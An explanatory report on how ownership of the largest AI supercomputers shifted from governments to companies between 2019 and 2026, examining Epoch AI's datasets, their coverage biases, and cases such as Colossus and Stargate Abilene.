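# The shift from government to company ownership of the largest AI supercomputers

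## What counts as an AI supercomputer, and how is its ownership measured?

An AI supercomputer is a large set of specialised processors on one site that a developer can use to train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2019 the most powerful one on public record was Summit, a US Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that scientists from many fields used for research. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis to train its chatbot, Grok. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's computing performance, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $200 million for Summit's.

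Ownership of smaller AI supercomputers shifted in the same way. Most figures on this shift come from a single dataset, published in April 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies owned less than 40% of documented AI supercomputing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects statistics on AI and now maintains the dataset.

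What those percentages mean depends on how performance is measured and which machines the data includes. It also depends on which company counts as the owner when one holds the land, another holds the chips, and a third does the computing.

### Chips, number formats and units

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, called matrices. An AI chip is a processor designed for this arithmetic. The best known are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Three successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the V100, the A100 and the H100, dominated from 2019 to 2025.

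How fast such a chip runs depends on the length of the numbers it works with, so a stated speed means little without the number format. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving loses some precision but saves memory and computation. Pilz and colleagues compare this to writing "$15 billion" instead of $15,228,349,053.84. Many scientific simulations need the longer formats, but neural networks can work with shorter ones. Developers trained neural networks mainly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits in the late 2010s, and seemed to be moving to 8 bits by 2025.

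The standard measure in the dataset is 16-bit FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FLOP is short for floating-point operation). To get it for a whole system, one takes the peak speed that the manufacturer advertises for one chip and multiplies by the number of chips. Summit had 27,648 V100s, each with a peak of about 125 trillion operations per second:

27,648 × 1.25 × 10^14 ≈ 3.46 × 10^18 16-bit FLOP/s

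A footnote in the paper mistakenly gives Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10^19. The paper's table of leading systems lists 3.46 × 10^18, and only this figure fits the claim that Colossus, at about 2.0 × 10^20, had over 50 times Summit's performance.

In real use, chips perform well below their theoretical peak. When estimating how large a machine a training run needs, Pilz and colleagues assume that developers get about 40% of peak performance from their chips. Some chips get closer to their peak than others. SemiAnalysis, for instance, judged AMD's MI300X less useful for large-scale training than the H100, although its theoretical performance is higher. Peak performance is also a poor guide to inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, where memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, keeps up with the H100 on certain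 inference jobs with a seventh of the raw computing power. The ownership shares therefore describe capacity to train models, and only as well as chip specifications can indicate it.

Because numbers like 10^18 are hard to picture, many writers convert them into H100-equivalents, which are a system's performance divided by that of one H100. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, about eight times that of a V100, so Summit comes to 3,492 H100-equivalents.

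Pilz and colleagues warn that the H100-equivalent is not a standardised unit, and their paper calculates it in two ways. The table of leading systems divides each system's 16-bit performance by the H100's 16-bit performance. The comparison of countries takes each system's performance in the lowest-precision format its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divides it by the H100's 8-bit performance, which is about twice its 16-bit performance. A chip with no fast 8-bit mode therefore counts for about half as many H100-equivalents under the second method. The paper gives China 110,000 H100-equivalents by that method and a total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing that total by one H100's 16-bit performance gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents for the same machines.

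### Why the TOP500 cannot settle it

The TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers published since 1993, is a poor guide to who owns the largest AI systems, for two reasons. First, submission is voluntary, and the companies that own many of these systems have little reason to take part, because the test ties up engineers and expensive hardware that could be earning money, and a published result gives competitors information. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. The list therefore over-represents public laboratories and understates the share owned by companies. Second, the ranking uses a test called LINPACK, which times the solution of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic and is a poor measure of AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK results, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, as Pilz and colleagues point out. In 8-bit arithmetic,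 Eagle is almost seven times as fast, because it has GPUs and Fugaku has no AI chips. Newer tests measure performance in shorter number formats, but few owners have adopted them.

### Building the dataset

Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it contains AI chips, is large for its time, and sits on one contiguous campus. They needed a definition they could apply without inside access, often using only a press release.

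The dataset's criteria for chips start from an existing Epoch list of machine learning hardware. A processor missing from the list can still count if it handles the number formats common in AI training, has fast memory and circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, and has been used to train a notable model. These criteria leave room for judgement. The dataset includes Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine with more than 100,000 processors, though this was an uncertain call because those processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Including OceanLight makes it the leading system of mid-2021.

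A system is "large for its time" if, when it starts up, it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. At the start of 2019, the leader was Summit, with 27,648 V100s, so a new system needed about 280. In March 2025, when Colossus led, a new system needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents. For this test, systems are compared at their highest speed in any number format from 32 bits down to 8, but the trends and main ownership shares are calculated from 16-bit performance.

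The campus rule was a compromise. The most accurate definition would have counted any set of chips that can train one model together, however far apart, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both spread training runs over several sites. But applying that definition requires details of the network between sites, which owners almost never publish. A fixed radius of two or five miles would have required exact locations, which most owners do not give. A single building would have been too narrow, since fast links can join chips in several buildings into one machine. Machines whose internal network may be too weak for efficient training also count, because an owner can replace the network for roughly 10–20% of the system's cost.

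To find possible systems, a program ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025 and kept the top 10 to 30 results for each phrase. It also ran queries by country and year, such as "Albania AI supercomputer". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read the resulting pages and listed every system they named, with chip types and counts where it found them. After repeated names were removed, the list had about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 websites.

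People then looked for public information on each candidate's chips, start date, performance, owner and location, and entered those that met the definition in the dataset. An Epoch staff member rechecked more than 500 of the key entries, especially the very large ones, the Chinese ones and the outliers.

Besides searching the web, the researchers used the TOP500, Epoch's database of notable AI models, industry benchmark results, a GPU rental marketplace and newsletters. Despite its faults, the TOP500 usually lists the number of processor cores in a machine's accelerators, from which the researchers could work out the number of chips. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper does not disclose their methods, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost their content or began to serve malware.

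In the data, a system's starting date is usually the day someone first reported that it existed, which the authors expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. Some sizes are estimates based on vague wording. For example, Amazon's cloud division advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, so the authors had to choose a number.

All this produced 825 entries. For the ownership shares Pilz and colleagues used 470 of them:

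| Filter | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | – | 825 |
| Below the 1% threshold (85) or unsuitable for other reasons, such as the type of chip (14) | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty rated lower than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, but not running by March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

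Of the 470 supercomputers, 389 started operating in 2019 or later. The other 81 are older and are needed to establish which supercomputers already existed when the study period began.

The filters are strict and probably affect the sectors unequally. An entry is excluded if there is more than a 25% chance that it duplicates another, so the rule must exclude some real machines. The authors also found the single-campus condition particularly hard to verify in company reports. A national laboratory names its machine and gives its location, whereas a company may announce only how many GPUs it has. If anything, these two steps should lower the company share. Excluding planned systems removes the most computing power. They would have added another 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in all the confirmed operational systems combined.

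### From owners to shares

Each system gets one of three labels according to its owner:

- **Private:** the owner is a company.
- **Public:** the owner is a government body or a university.
- **Public/private:** the system has owners from both sectors, or a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project.

Supercomputers are labelled by type of owner, whatever work they do. A company machine used only for publishable science counts as private, and a university cluster counts as public even if the university is a private foundation. The 25% rule works in only one direction, moving subsidised company projects out of the private class. In Epoch AI's version of the table, one entry labelled mixed is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with owners from the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It doesn't affect the shares because it is only planned. Arrangements like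 this one, and national programmes on company hardware, are hard to classify, and they have become more common as governments have begun to build again.

When an owner enlarges a supercomputer, the dataset has separate entries for the earlier and later stages. Colossus's 200,000 chips, for example, belong to what the paper calls phase 2. Counting both stages would count the older chips twice, so the paper stops counting the earlier entry on the day the later one starts up. It describes no similar rule for a machine that its owner switches off without a successor, but the effect can only be small, since Summit amounts to about 0.3% of the dataset's total in 2025.

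A class's share on a given date is the total performance of its running systems divided by the total performance of all running systems. Four invented systems illustrate the calculation, with performance in units of 10^18 16-bit FLOP/s.

| System | Owner | Performance | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A national laboratory | 4 | 2019 |
| B | A company | 2 | 2019 |
| C | The same company, extending B on the same campus | 12 (including B's chips) | 2022 |
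| D | A university and a company jointly | 2 | 2022 |

In 2019 only A and B are running. The total is 6, the private share is 2/6, or 33%, and the public share is 67%. In 2022 C replaces B, and the total becomes 4 + 12 + 2 = 18. The private share is 12/18, or 67%. The laboratory's 4 units make the public share 22%, and the joint system accounts for the remaining 11%. Counting B as well as C would make the private share 14/20, or 70%, which is three points too high.

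In this example, the laboratory's share fell from 67% to 22% even though its machine did not change, because a share measures one sector relative to the other. The calculation also weights systems by size, regardless of how many each sector owns. Only one of the three systems running in 2022 belongs to a company alone, but its size determines the result.

In the real data, private systems' share of total 16-bit performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The mixed class made up the remaining 5% or so in 2025. The data end in March 2025, so they exclude systems that began operating later.

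The choice of number format changes the result only slightly. If each system is measured by its fastest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic, the private share in 2025 is about 85%, compared with about 80% using 16-bit speeds alone. The share probably rises because companies bought most of the recent chips, which gain the most from 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure is the more conservative estimate, and 92% of the systems in the analysis have chips that support that format.

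Epoch AI's page for the dataset, now called *GPU Clusters*, describes the move from 40% to 80% as a change in the private sector's share of "global AI computing capacity". This is a slightly stronger claim than the paper supports, because the percentages are shares of the systems found for the dataset, which the paper estimates to be 10–20% of what exists. The difference is very unlikely to affect the direction of the shift, but it might affect the exact percentages.

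### Owner, operator and tenant

The laboratory that owns a government supercomputer usually also runs it and decides who may use it. In the commercial world, these roles are separate. The owner holds title to the machines, the operator keeps them running, and the tenant pays to compute on them. Epoch AI's data table lists owner and users in separate columns, and the ownership shares depend only on the owner.

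OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can share the ownership and operation of one site. It was the first location of Stargate, the data-center programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025, but OpenAI owns none of the real estate. According to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, the developer Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and supplying the power infrastructure. Another developer, Crusoe, constructs the buildings. Its joint-venture partners are two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Converge Digest. The data-center directory Baxtel lists Crusoe as leasing the eight buildings to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI.

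OpenAI does not seem to own the chips either. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, asked why OpenAI did not buy them from NVIDIA, and answered that it had neither $40 billion to spare nor its own data-center space to put them in. He noted that Microsoft nearly became another intermediary, renting the servers from Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* explicitly names Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user at a second Stargate site, 20 kilometres from the one in Abilene. The arrangement at Abilene appears to be the same, with Oracle as owner and operator and OpenAI as tenant.

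In March 2026, Crusoe had finished two of the site's eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI and was to complete the other six by the end of the year, according to an Associated Press report in WTOP News, *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* said the six would be finished by the middle of the year, for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts. Baxtel's listing, whose latest entry dates from September 2026, describes the site as fully operational, with an expansion under way and some phases cancelled.

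OpenAI and Oracle dropped another lease that would have brought them closer to 2 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the land instead. Crusoe is putting up two more buildings there with their own power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, updated in July 2026, lists Microsoft as the owner and likely user of the chips.

So one tract of land will hold ten buildings and, probably, machines belonging to two owners. A rule that counts each contiguous campus as one AI supercomputer does not fit this well. Epoch lists the extension as a separate data center, which seems right, since nothing suggests that Oracle's chips and Microsoft's will ever work on the same training run. Counting them together or separately makes no difference to the private share. President Trump was the first to announce Stargate officially, but every party in the Abilene chain is a company, so the machines count as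 private whichever party is considered the owner.

Colossus is the clearer and more surprising case, because the tenant competes directly with the owner. Early in 2026 xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In May the merged company agreed to let Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use the original Memphis machine, by then called Colossus 1. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* relays press reports that Anthropic was taking all of its capacity, more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic needed it mainly to serve paying customers, who had been running into usage limits. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that SpaceX could spare the machine because its mix of GPU types makes it awkward for training, and the next version of Grok was already training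 at the newer Colossus 2.

SpaceX disclosed the terms of its deal with Anthropic when it filed to sell shares to the public, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage. The contracts, called "Cloud Services Agreements", cover capacity at both Colossus sites. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after starting lower in May and June, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up these payments to get the total in its title. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) later gave a much higher figure, but only second-hand. It relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's own share-sale filing puts the contract at up to $84.5 billion, with the same notice period.

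"Cloud services" suggests that SpaceX still runs the machines and sells access to them, which would make it the owner and operator, and Anthropic a tenant. The distinction matters because of the notice clause. Anthropic may have the use of everything in Colossus 1, a machine that led the world in March 2025, but it could lose that access in three months, and SpaceX would regain use of the chips.

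The private share depends on who owns a supercomputer, so it does not change when someone else uses the system. Colossus was private when xAI trained Grok on it, is private while Anthropic serves Claude from it, and would still be private if SpaceX rented all of it to the Department of Energy. Pilz and colleagues caution that a low public share does not by itself mean that public bodies lack access, because they can rent company systems through the cloud. They do have to pay the owner's price, however, and Pilz and colleagues add that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can be too expensive for academic researchers.

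## How much could missing systems change the result?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset contained 10–20% of existing AI supercomputing performance in early 2025. Apart from chance errors, the missing systems make the ownership shares wrong only if companies own a different proportion of the missing performance than of the recorded performance. They probably own a larger proportion, because governments tend to announce their machines and companies often don't. In that case, the company shares of 40% for 2019 and 80% for 2025 are both too low. The 2019 figure may be too low by much more, so the company share may have grown less between those years than the data suggest, and companies may have overtaken governments earlier.

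### Four estimates of coverage

The researchers estimated coverage, the fraction of existing performance that the dataset records, by comparing their data with four kinds of outside figures, starting with chip production.

| Chip | Estimated production to the end of 2024 | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
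| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| NVIDIA chips for China (H20, H800, A800) | over 1.2 million | 2,000 | under 1% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| All types | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9.2–12.5% |

The production figures are rough. The H100 estimate depends on whether NVIDIA made 2 million or 4 million of them in 2024, and the TPU estimate is based on the assumption that Google made 2 million in 2024, the number reported for 2023. The paper's arithmetic is also slightly off, since 830,000 is 18–33% of the H100 estimate. These figures count chips, and the dataset probably covers a somewhat larger fraction of performance, because it is most complete for the H100, one of the fastest chips in wide use at the time.

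A second comparison used press and analyst reports of how many chips each large company owned at the end of 2024. The dataset covered 43% of Meta's H100s and 14–25% of Microsoft's, but only about 5% of Google's (excluding TPUs), 3% of ByteDance's chips of that generation, and none of Apple's or Tencent's. For Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the paper gives 0% in one place and 10% in another. The difference probably comes from a batch of 20,000 H100s that AWS announced in 2023 without saying whether they were all on one campus. Coverage for the eight companies together was about 15%.

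For China, the comparison is with an estimate of the country's total 16-bit computing performance by the market research firm IDC. The Chinese systems in the dataset amounted to 14% of that total in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Some of IDC's total falls outside the definition of an AI supercomputer, so the true coverage is a little higher. This is the only comparison that goes back as far as 2020, and it shows no clear trend.

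The researchers searched the dataset for the machines used in the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. They found a plausible match for 12. Three of those matches are unconfirmed, and another three machines were in the dataset only because of reports about the training run itself. The dataset is missing the machines that trained GPT-4o and the three Claude models on the list.

These results agree well enough to support 10–20% as an overall figure. A more recent count from public sources has a similar gap. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, found about 461,000 working NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation in July 2026, which is 10–18% of the number NVIDIA had probably made by the end of 2024.

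But none of the four comparisons measures how much of the public sector's computing performance the dataset covers. The figures for chip production and for China combine all owners, and the other two comparisons mostly concern companies.

### Why government machines are easier to find

Pilz and colleagues believe their coverage of government systems is much better than their coverage of company systems, because governments are more open about their projects. A company can impress investors by announcing a huge machine, but the announcement, like a TOP500 entry, also helps competitors. A company that publicises its largest system gains nothing by listing its smaller ones.

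Coverage also depends on who made the chips. NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and have a reason to advertise successful projects. Google uses its TPUs in its own data centers and rarely publishes details of them, which is why millions of TPUs are missing from the data. Chinese companies may also want to avoid attention from American regulators, especially if they have smuggled chips. The paper cites an estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

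Air Street Press's data has the same imbalance. Its figures for national supercomputers are exact where the owners publish them, but those for large private fleets are best estimates.

Some government machines are missing too. A dataset built from public reports can't include classified systems, and China has become more secretive about its government machines since the United States imposed sanctions on several of its national supercomputing centers. Nobody has published an estimate of these systems' combined performance.

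Despite this, Pilz and colleagues call the overall distribution in their data "broadly representative". They decline to compare individual companies or chip types because coverage varies too much between them, and the same objection applies to comparing companies with governments. They defend the ownership finding on the grounds that the shift is large and appears throughout the dataset. We can calculate how much bias it would take to overturn that finding.

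### Correcting the shares

If we knew the coverage of each sector, we could correct the shares by dividing each sector's recorded performance by its coverage. A sector with 60 recorded units and 50% coverage really has 120 units. Let P and G be the recorded performance of the private and public sectors, and let c_P and c_G be their coverage. Then:

true private share = (P ÷ c_P) / (P ÷ c_P + G ÷ c_G)

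Multiplying the top and bottom by c_G leaves only the ratio of the two coverage rates, r = c_G ÷ c_P:

true private share = rP / (rP + G)

So we only need to know the ratio of the two rates, which is the share of public computing performance the dataset includes divided by the share of private performance it includes.

In 2019, the recorded figures were about 40 for companies (P) and 60 for the public sector (G). If public systems were 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as company systems, the adjusted company figure (rP) was also about 60, so companies already owned about half of the total.

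Suppose that the dataset covered 50% of public performance and only 10% of private performance, so that r is 5. In 2019, companies would have had 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 units and the public sector 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120, which makes the private share 400/520, or 77%. In 2025, with P at 80 and G at 15, the same coverage gives 800/830, or 96%. The 2025 figure leaves out the mixed class, and treating that class as public would lower it to 95%.

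The rates of 50% and 10% are illustrative, but they fit the known total because they imply that the dataset covered about 11% of all performance in 2025. Other values of r give the following shares, again without the mixed class.

| r (public coverage ÷ private coverage) | Private share, 2019 | Private share, 2025 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 73% | 48 |
| 1 (no correction) | 40% | 84% | 44 |
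| 1.5 | 50% | 89% | 39 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27 |
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 19 |

The company majority in 2025 is very hard to overturn. The company share would fall to half only if r were below 0.19, meaning that company systems were more than five times as likely as public ones to be recorded. At the upper limit, if the dataset contained every public system and 15% of company performance, r would be 6.7 and the company share 97%.

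The public majority in 2019 is much more fragile, since an r of 1.5 is enough to remove it. Companies also probably overtook governments earlier than the uncorrected shares imply. The true totals are equal when rP = G, which happens at a recorded private share of 1/(1 + r). If r is 1.5, companies matched governments when their recorded share was 40%, in around 2019. If r is 5, they did so at a recorded share of 17%, some time before the study period began.

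Pilz and colleagues write that their data "may even underestimate this shift", because companies publish less about their systems. This means that companies owned a larger share than the data indicate, but not necessarily that the shift was larger. If r was above 1 and stayed the same, the correction raises the companies' 2019 share more than their 2025 share, so the increase in percentage points gets smaller.

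Another measure of the shift is the ratio of recorded company performance to recorded public performance, which rose eightfold, from about 0.67 in 2019 to 5.3 in 2025. A constant r would not change the eightfold rise, because it multiplies both ratios. Epoch AI estimates that total recorded performance grew 2.7 times a year for companies and 1.8 times a year for the public sector. Each sector's rate would stay the same if the dataset had always covered the same fraction of that sector's performance.

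The claim would be right if public coverage had risen relative to private coverage. Suppose that coverage of the two sectors was equal in 2019, but that public coverage was five times private coverage by 2025. The private share would then have risen from 40% to 96%, an increase of 56 points rather than 44. Coverage could have changed in this way if companies became more secretive as competition in AI grew.

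However, r may already have been high in 2019, judging by how the researchers searched for older systems. They used about 80% fewer search terms for 2016 to 2018 than for later years, and every machine that existed at the start of 2019 dates from that period or earlier. They also went through the TOP500 lists back to June 2014, where they would have found many of the large government machines anyway. Company clusters were easier to miss because their owners had less reason to submit them to the TOP500. The private share for 2019 is therefore probably the least reliable number in the series.

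### An outside check on 2019

Figures on chip sales offer a partial check. Epoch AI's table of NVIDIA chip production gives a running total of about 2.6 × 10^19 for early 2019, mostly from the Volta generation, which includes the V100. If the total is in 16-bit operations per second, NVIDIA's chips had the combined performance of between seven and eight Summits.

To own 60% of that, governments and universities would have needed the equivalent of four and a half Summits. Summit and its smaller government counterpart, Sierra, would have supplied less than half of this, and still smaller public clusters would have had to supply the rest. That is possible, but it seems like a lot, so companies probably owned more than 40% in 2019.

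This evidence is weak, though, because NVIDIA's total includes chips in clusters too small to count as AI supercomputers, and universities may have owned many of those. The total also excludes TPUs, but Google did not sell them, so adding them would only raise the company share.

NVIDIA's sales by type of customer would be a better test, but the breakdown that Epoch AI's *Methodology* compiles from NVIDIA's statements starts in mid-2024. For earlier sales, Epoch AI extends analysts' estimates back to 2023, with wider margins of error.

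### Who owns the chips sold since 2022

For recent years, counting chips sold works better than counting known machines. In April 2026 Epoch AI launched a second dataset, AI Chip Owners, which estimates how many chips were sold and divides them among their buyers. This method covers unannounced data centers because their chips are already in the sales total. Its errors come from estimating that total and each buyer's share of it.

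Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. NVIDIA has repeatedly stated that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts' estimates for 2024 attribute most of that half to four buyers: Microsoft (about 21% of NVIDIA's data-center revenue), Meta (11%), Amazon (8%), and Google (8%). Epoch AI checks the Microsoft and Meta shares against their spending on equipment and buildings. It also accounts for the biggest buyers' discount, which gets them 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average customer.

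Chips from other manufacturers are simpler to allocate. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers.

By this method, Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Google's TPUs, which the older dataset mostly lacks, account for almost 4 million of those, or about a fifth of all AI computing power.

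The new figures allow another test of the older dataset's coverage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, which implies nearly 7 million at the end of 2024. The systems in the older dataset came to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, about a sixth of that total and within the 10–20% range. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the same institute contributed to both.

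The new dataset has no category for governments. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists American national laboratories under "Other", along with smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support but companies mostly own. The "China" category includes all public and private buyers in mainland China.

But the named companies' holdings set a lower limit on the private share. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers had 71% of the total, the cloud company CoreWeave had 4% (the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s), and xAI had 3% (about 550,000), for a combined 78%. Even if governments had owned every other AI chip in the world, including all those in China, their share would have been only 22%.

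Companies own much of the remainder. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the NVIDIA chips that it can't assign to a particular buyer. It also notes that the estimates omit the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Including those chips would raise the private share further.

The 80% figure is for March 2025, when the lower limit was slightly smaller. If the hyperscalers' share rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, it was about 67% at that point. CoreWeave and xAI add roughly 7 points, bringing the total to about 74%. The private share would reach 80% if companies owned only about a quarter of the remaining chips, so the true figure was probably higher, as the correction for uneven coverage also suggests.

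These are shares of chips sold, some of which were not yet running. Installation takes one or two quarters, so Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' share of chips sold was rising by about one percentage point per quarter, so their share of working chips would be only a point or two lower.

This limit also covers secret government systems, which a search of public reports misses. If an intelligence agency buys NVIDIA chips, the sale is part of NVIDIA's revenue, and Epoch AI has assigned the chips to "Other" or "China" unless it has credited them to the wrong company. The same is true of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, and it assumes that none of them came from the stocks of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave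 or xAI.

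## How large is the gap between company and government systems, and why did it open?

In March 2025 the most powerful government machine on public record was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22% of the 16-bit performance of xAI's Colossus. In November 2026 El Capitan was probably still the most powerful government machine, but it had about 4% of the performance of the largest company site. Companies had bought many more chips, so the gap is mainly due to differences in money and in what each side wanted the machines for.

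### From Summit to Colossus

Pilz and colleagues provide most of the figures in this table. El Capitan's chip count and power are estimates from its TOP500 entry.

| System | Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US government | 28,000 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
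| El Capitan | US government | about 45,000 | about 44,000 | about 50 MW | $600 million |
| Meta's 2024 cluster | Meta | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) lists 11.34 million cores for El Capitan. Each of its AMD MI300A chips has 252 cores, counting 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 graphics units, so El Capitan has 45,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists its average power during the benchmark run as 29.69 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues multiply such averages by 1.5 to estimate the peak, then add an allowance for cooling and power conversion (12% for 2024). The result is about 50 megawatts.

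Chip counts did not rise steadily among the largest systems. Meta's cluster had fewer chips than Summit, and was seven times as powerful only because an H100 has about eight times the performance of a V100. El Capitan, which started up later in 2024, had almost twice the performance of Meta's cluster. So government machines were still close in size to the leading company systems until Colossus, which had more than four times as many chips as El Capitan and five times as many as any of the rest in the table.

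The gap between Colossus and El Capitan comes mainly from the number of chips. Both systems have chips roughly eight times as fast as Summit's, but El Capitan has only 1.6 times as many chips as Summit, while Colossus has seven times as many.

Leading public systems kept up with chip technology but added chips much more slowly than private ones. When Pilz and colleagues measured each machine in its fastest number format, performance per chip grew by a factor of about 1.75 a year in the leading public systems and 1.65 in the leading private ones. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.83 a year in private systems and only 1.11 in public ones, and the public figure is so uncertain that the number may not have grown at all.

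The leading company systems' computing performance at 16-bit precision grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public systems. If the two sectors had been growing at the same rate, a difference this large would have appeared by chance only about 2% of the time.

The costs in the table are less reliable than the chip counts. When owners hadn't published a cost, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by a list price, added the cost of servers and networking, and subtracted 15% for a bulk discount. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. Most published costs are for government machines, so the table partly compares published government costs with estimated company costs.

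On these figures, El Capitan delivers about 2.6 times as much 16-bit performance per dollar as Colossus. Lower prices for national laboratories may explain part of the difference. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge received a discount of nearly half on Summit's GPUs, and that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as the laboratories. Estimation error may also contribute. The twelvefold difference in cost between Colossus and El Capitan therefore overstates the difference in hardware, and there is no sign that governments fell behind by spending badly.

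### The gap in late 2026

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is now the largest company site by computing performance. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has the performance of 1.11 million H100s, 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

This estimate is better supported than most. Epoch AI counted cooling equipment in satellite and drone images and checked the result against the chip counts in SpaceX's share-sale filing. The site had 110,000 NVIDIA chips in its first cluster, another 110,000 in its second, and at least 220,000 in an expansion that Epoch AI believes was complete by mid-June 2026. The total is at least 440,000, about ten times as many as El Capitan has. The site's chips average 2.5 times the performance of an H100, while El Capitan's are each about equal to an H100, so the site has about 25 times El Capitan's performance.

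The number format hardly affects this result. Epoch AI calculates Colossus 2's H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance, while El Capitan's figure of 44,000 is based on 16-bit performance. But the chips in both machines, like the H100, run about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so each machine's H100-equivalent count is about the same in either format.

The ratio is a little lower for power. El Capitan's hardware probably needs about 45 megawatts at its peak, not counting cooling, and Colossus 2 has about 21 times as much. Colossus 2's capital cost is 60 times El Capitan's, but Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 probably covers more than the hardware cost used for El Capitan, and the laboratory's discount also widens the difference.

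Colossus 2 no longer holds the record for power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it second in November, behind the site of about 1,037 megawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. OpenAI's site in Abilene is third with 824 megawatts, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

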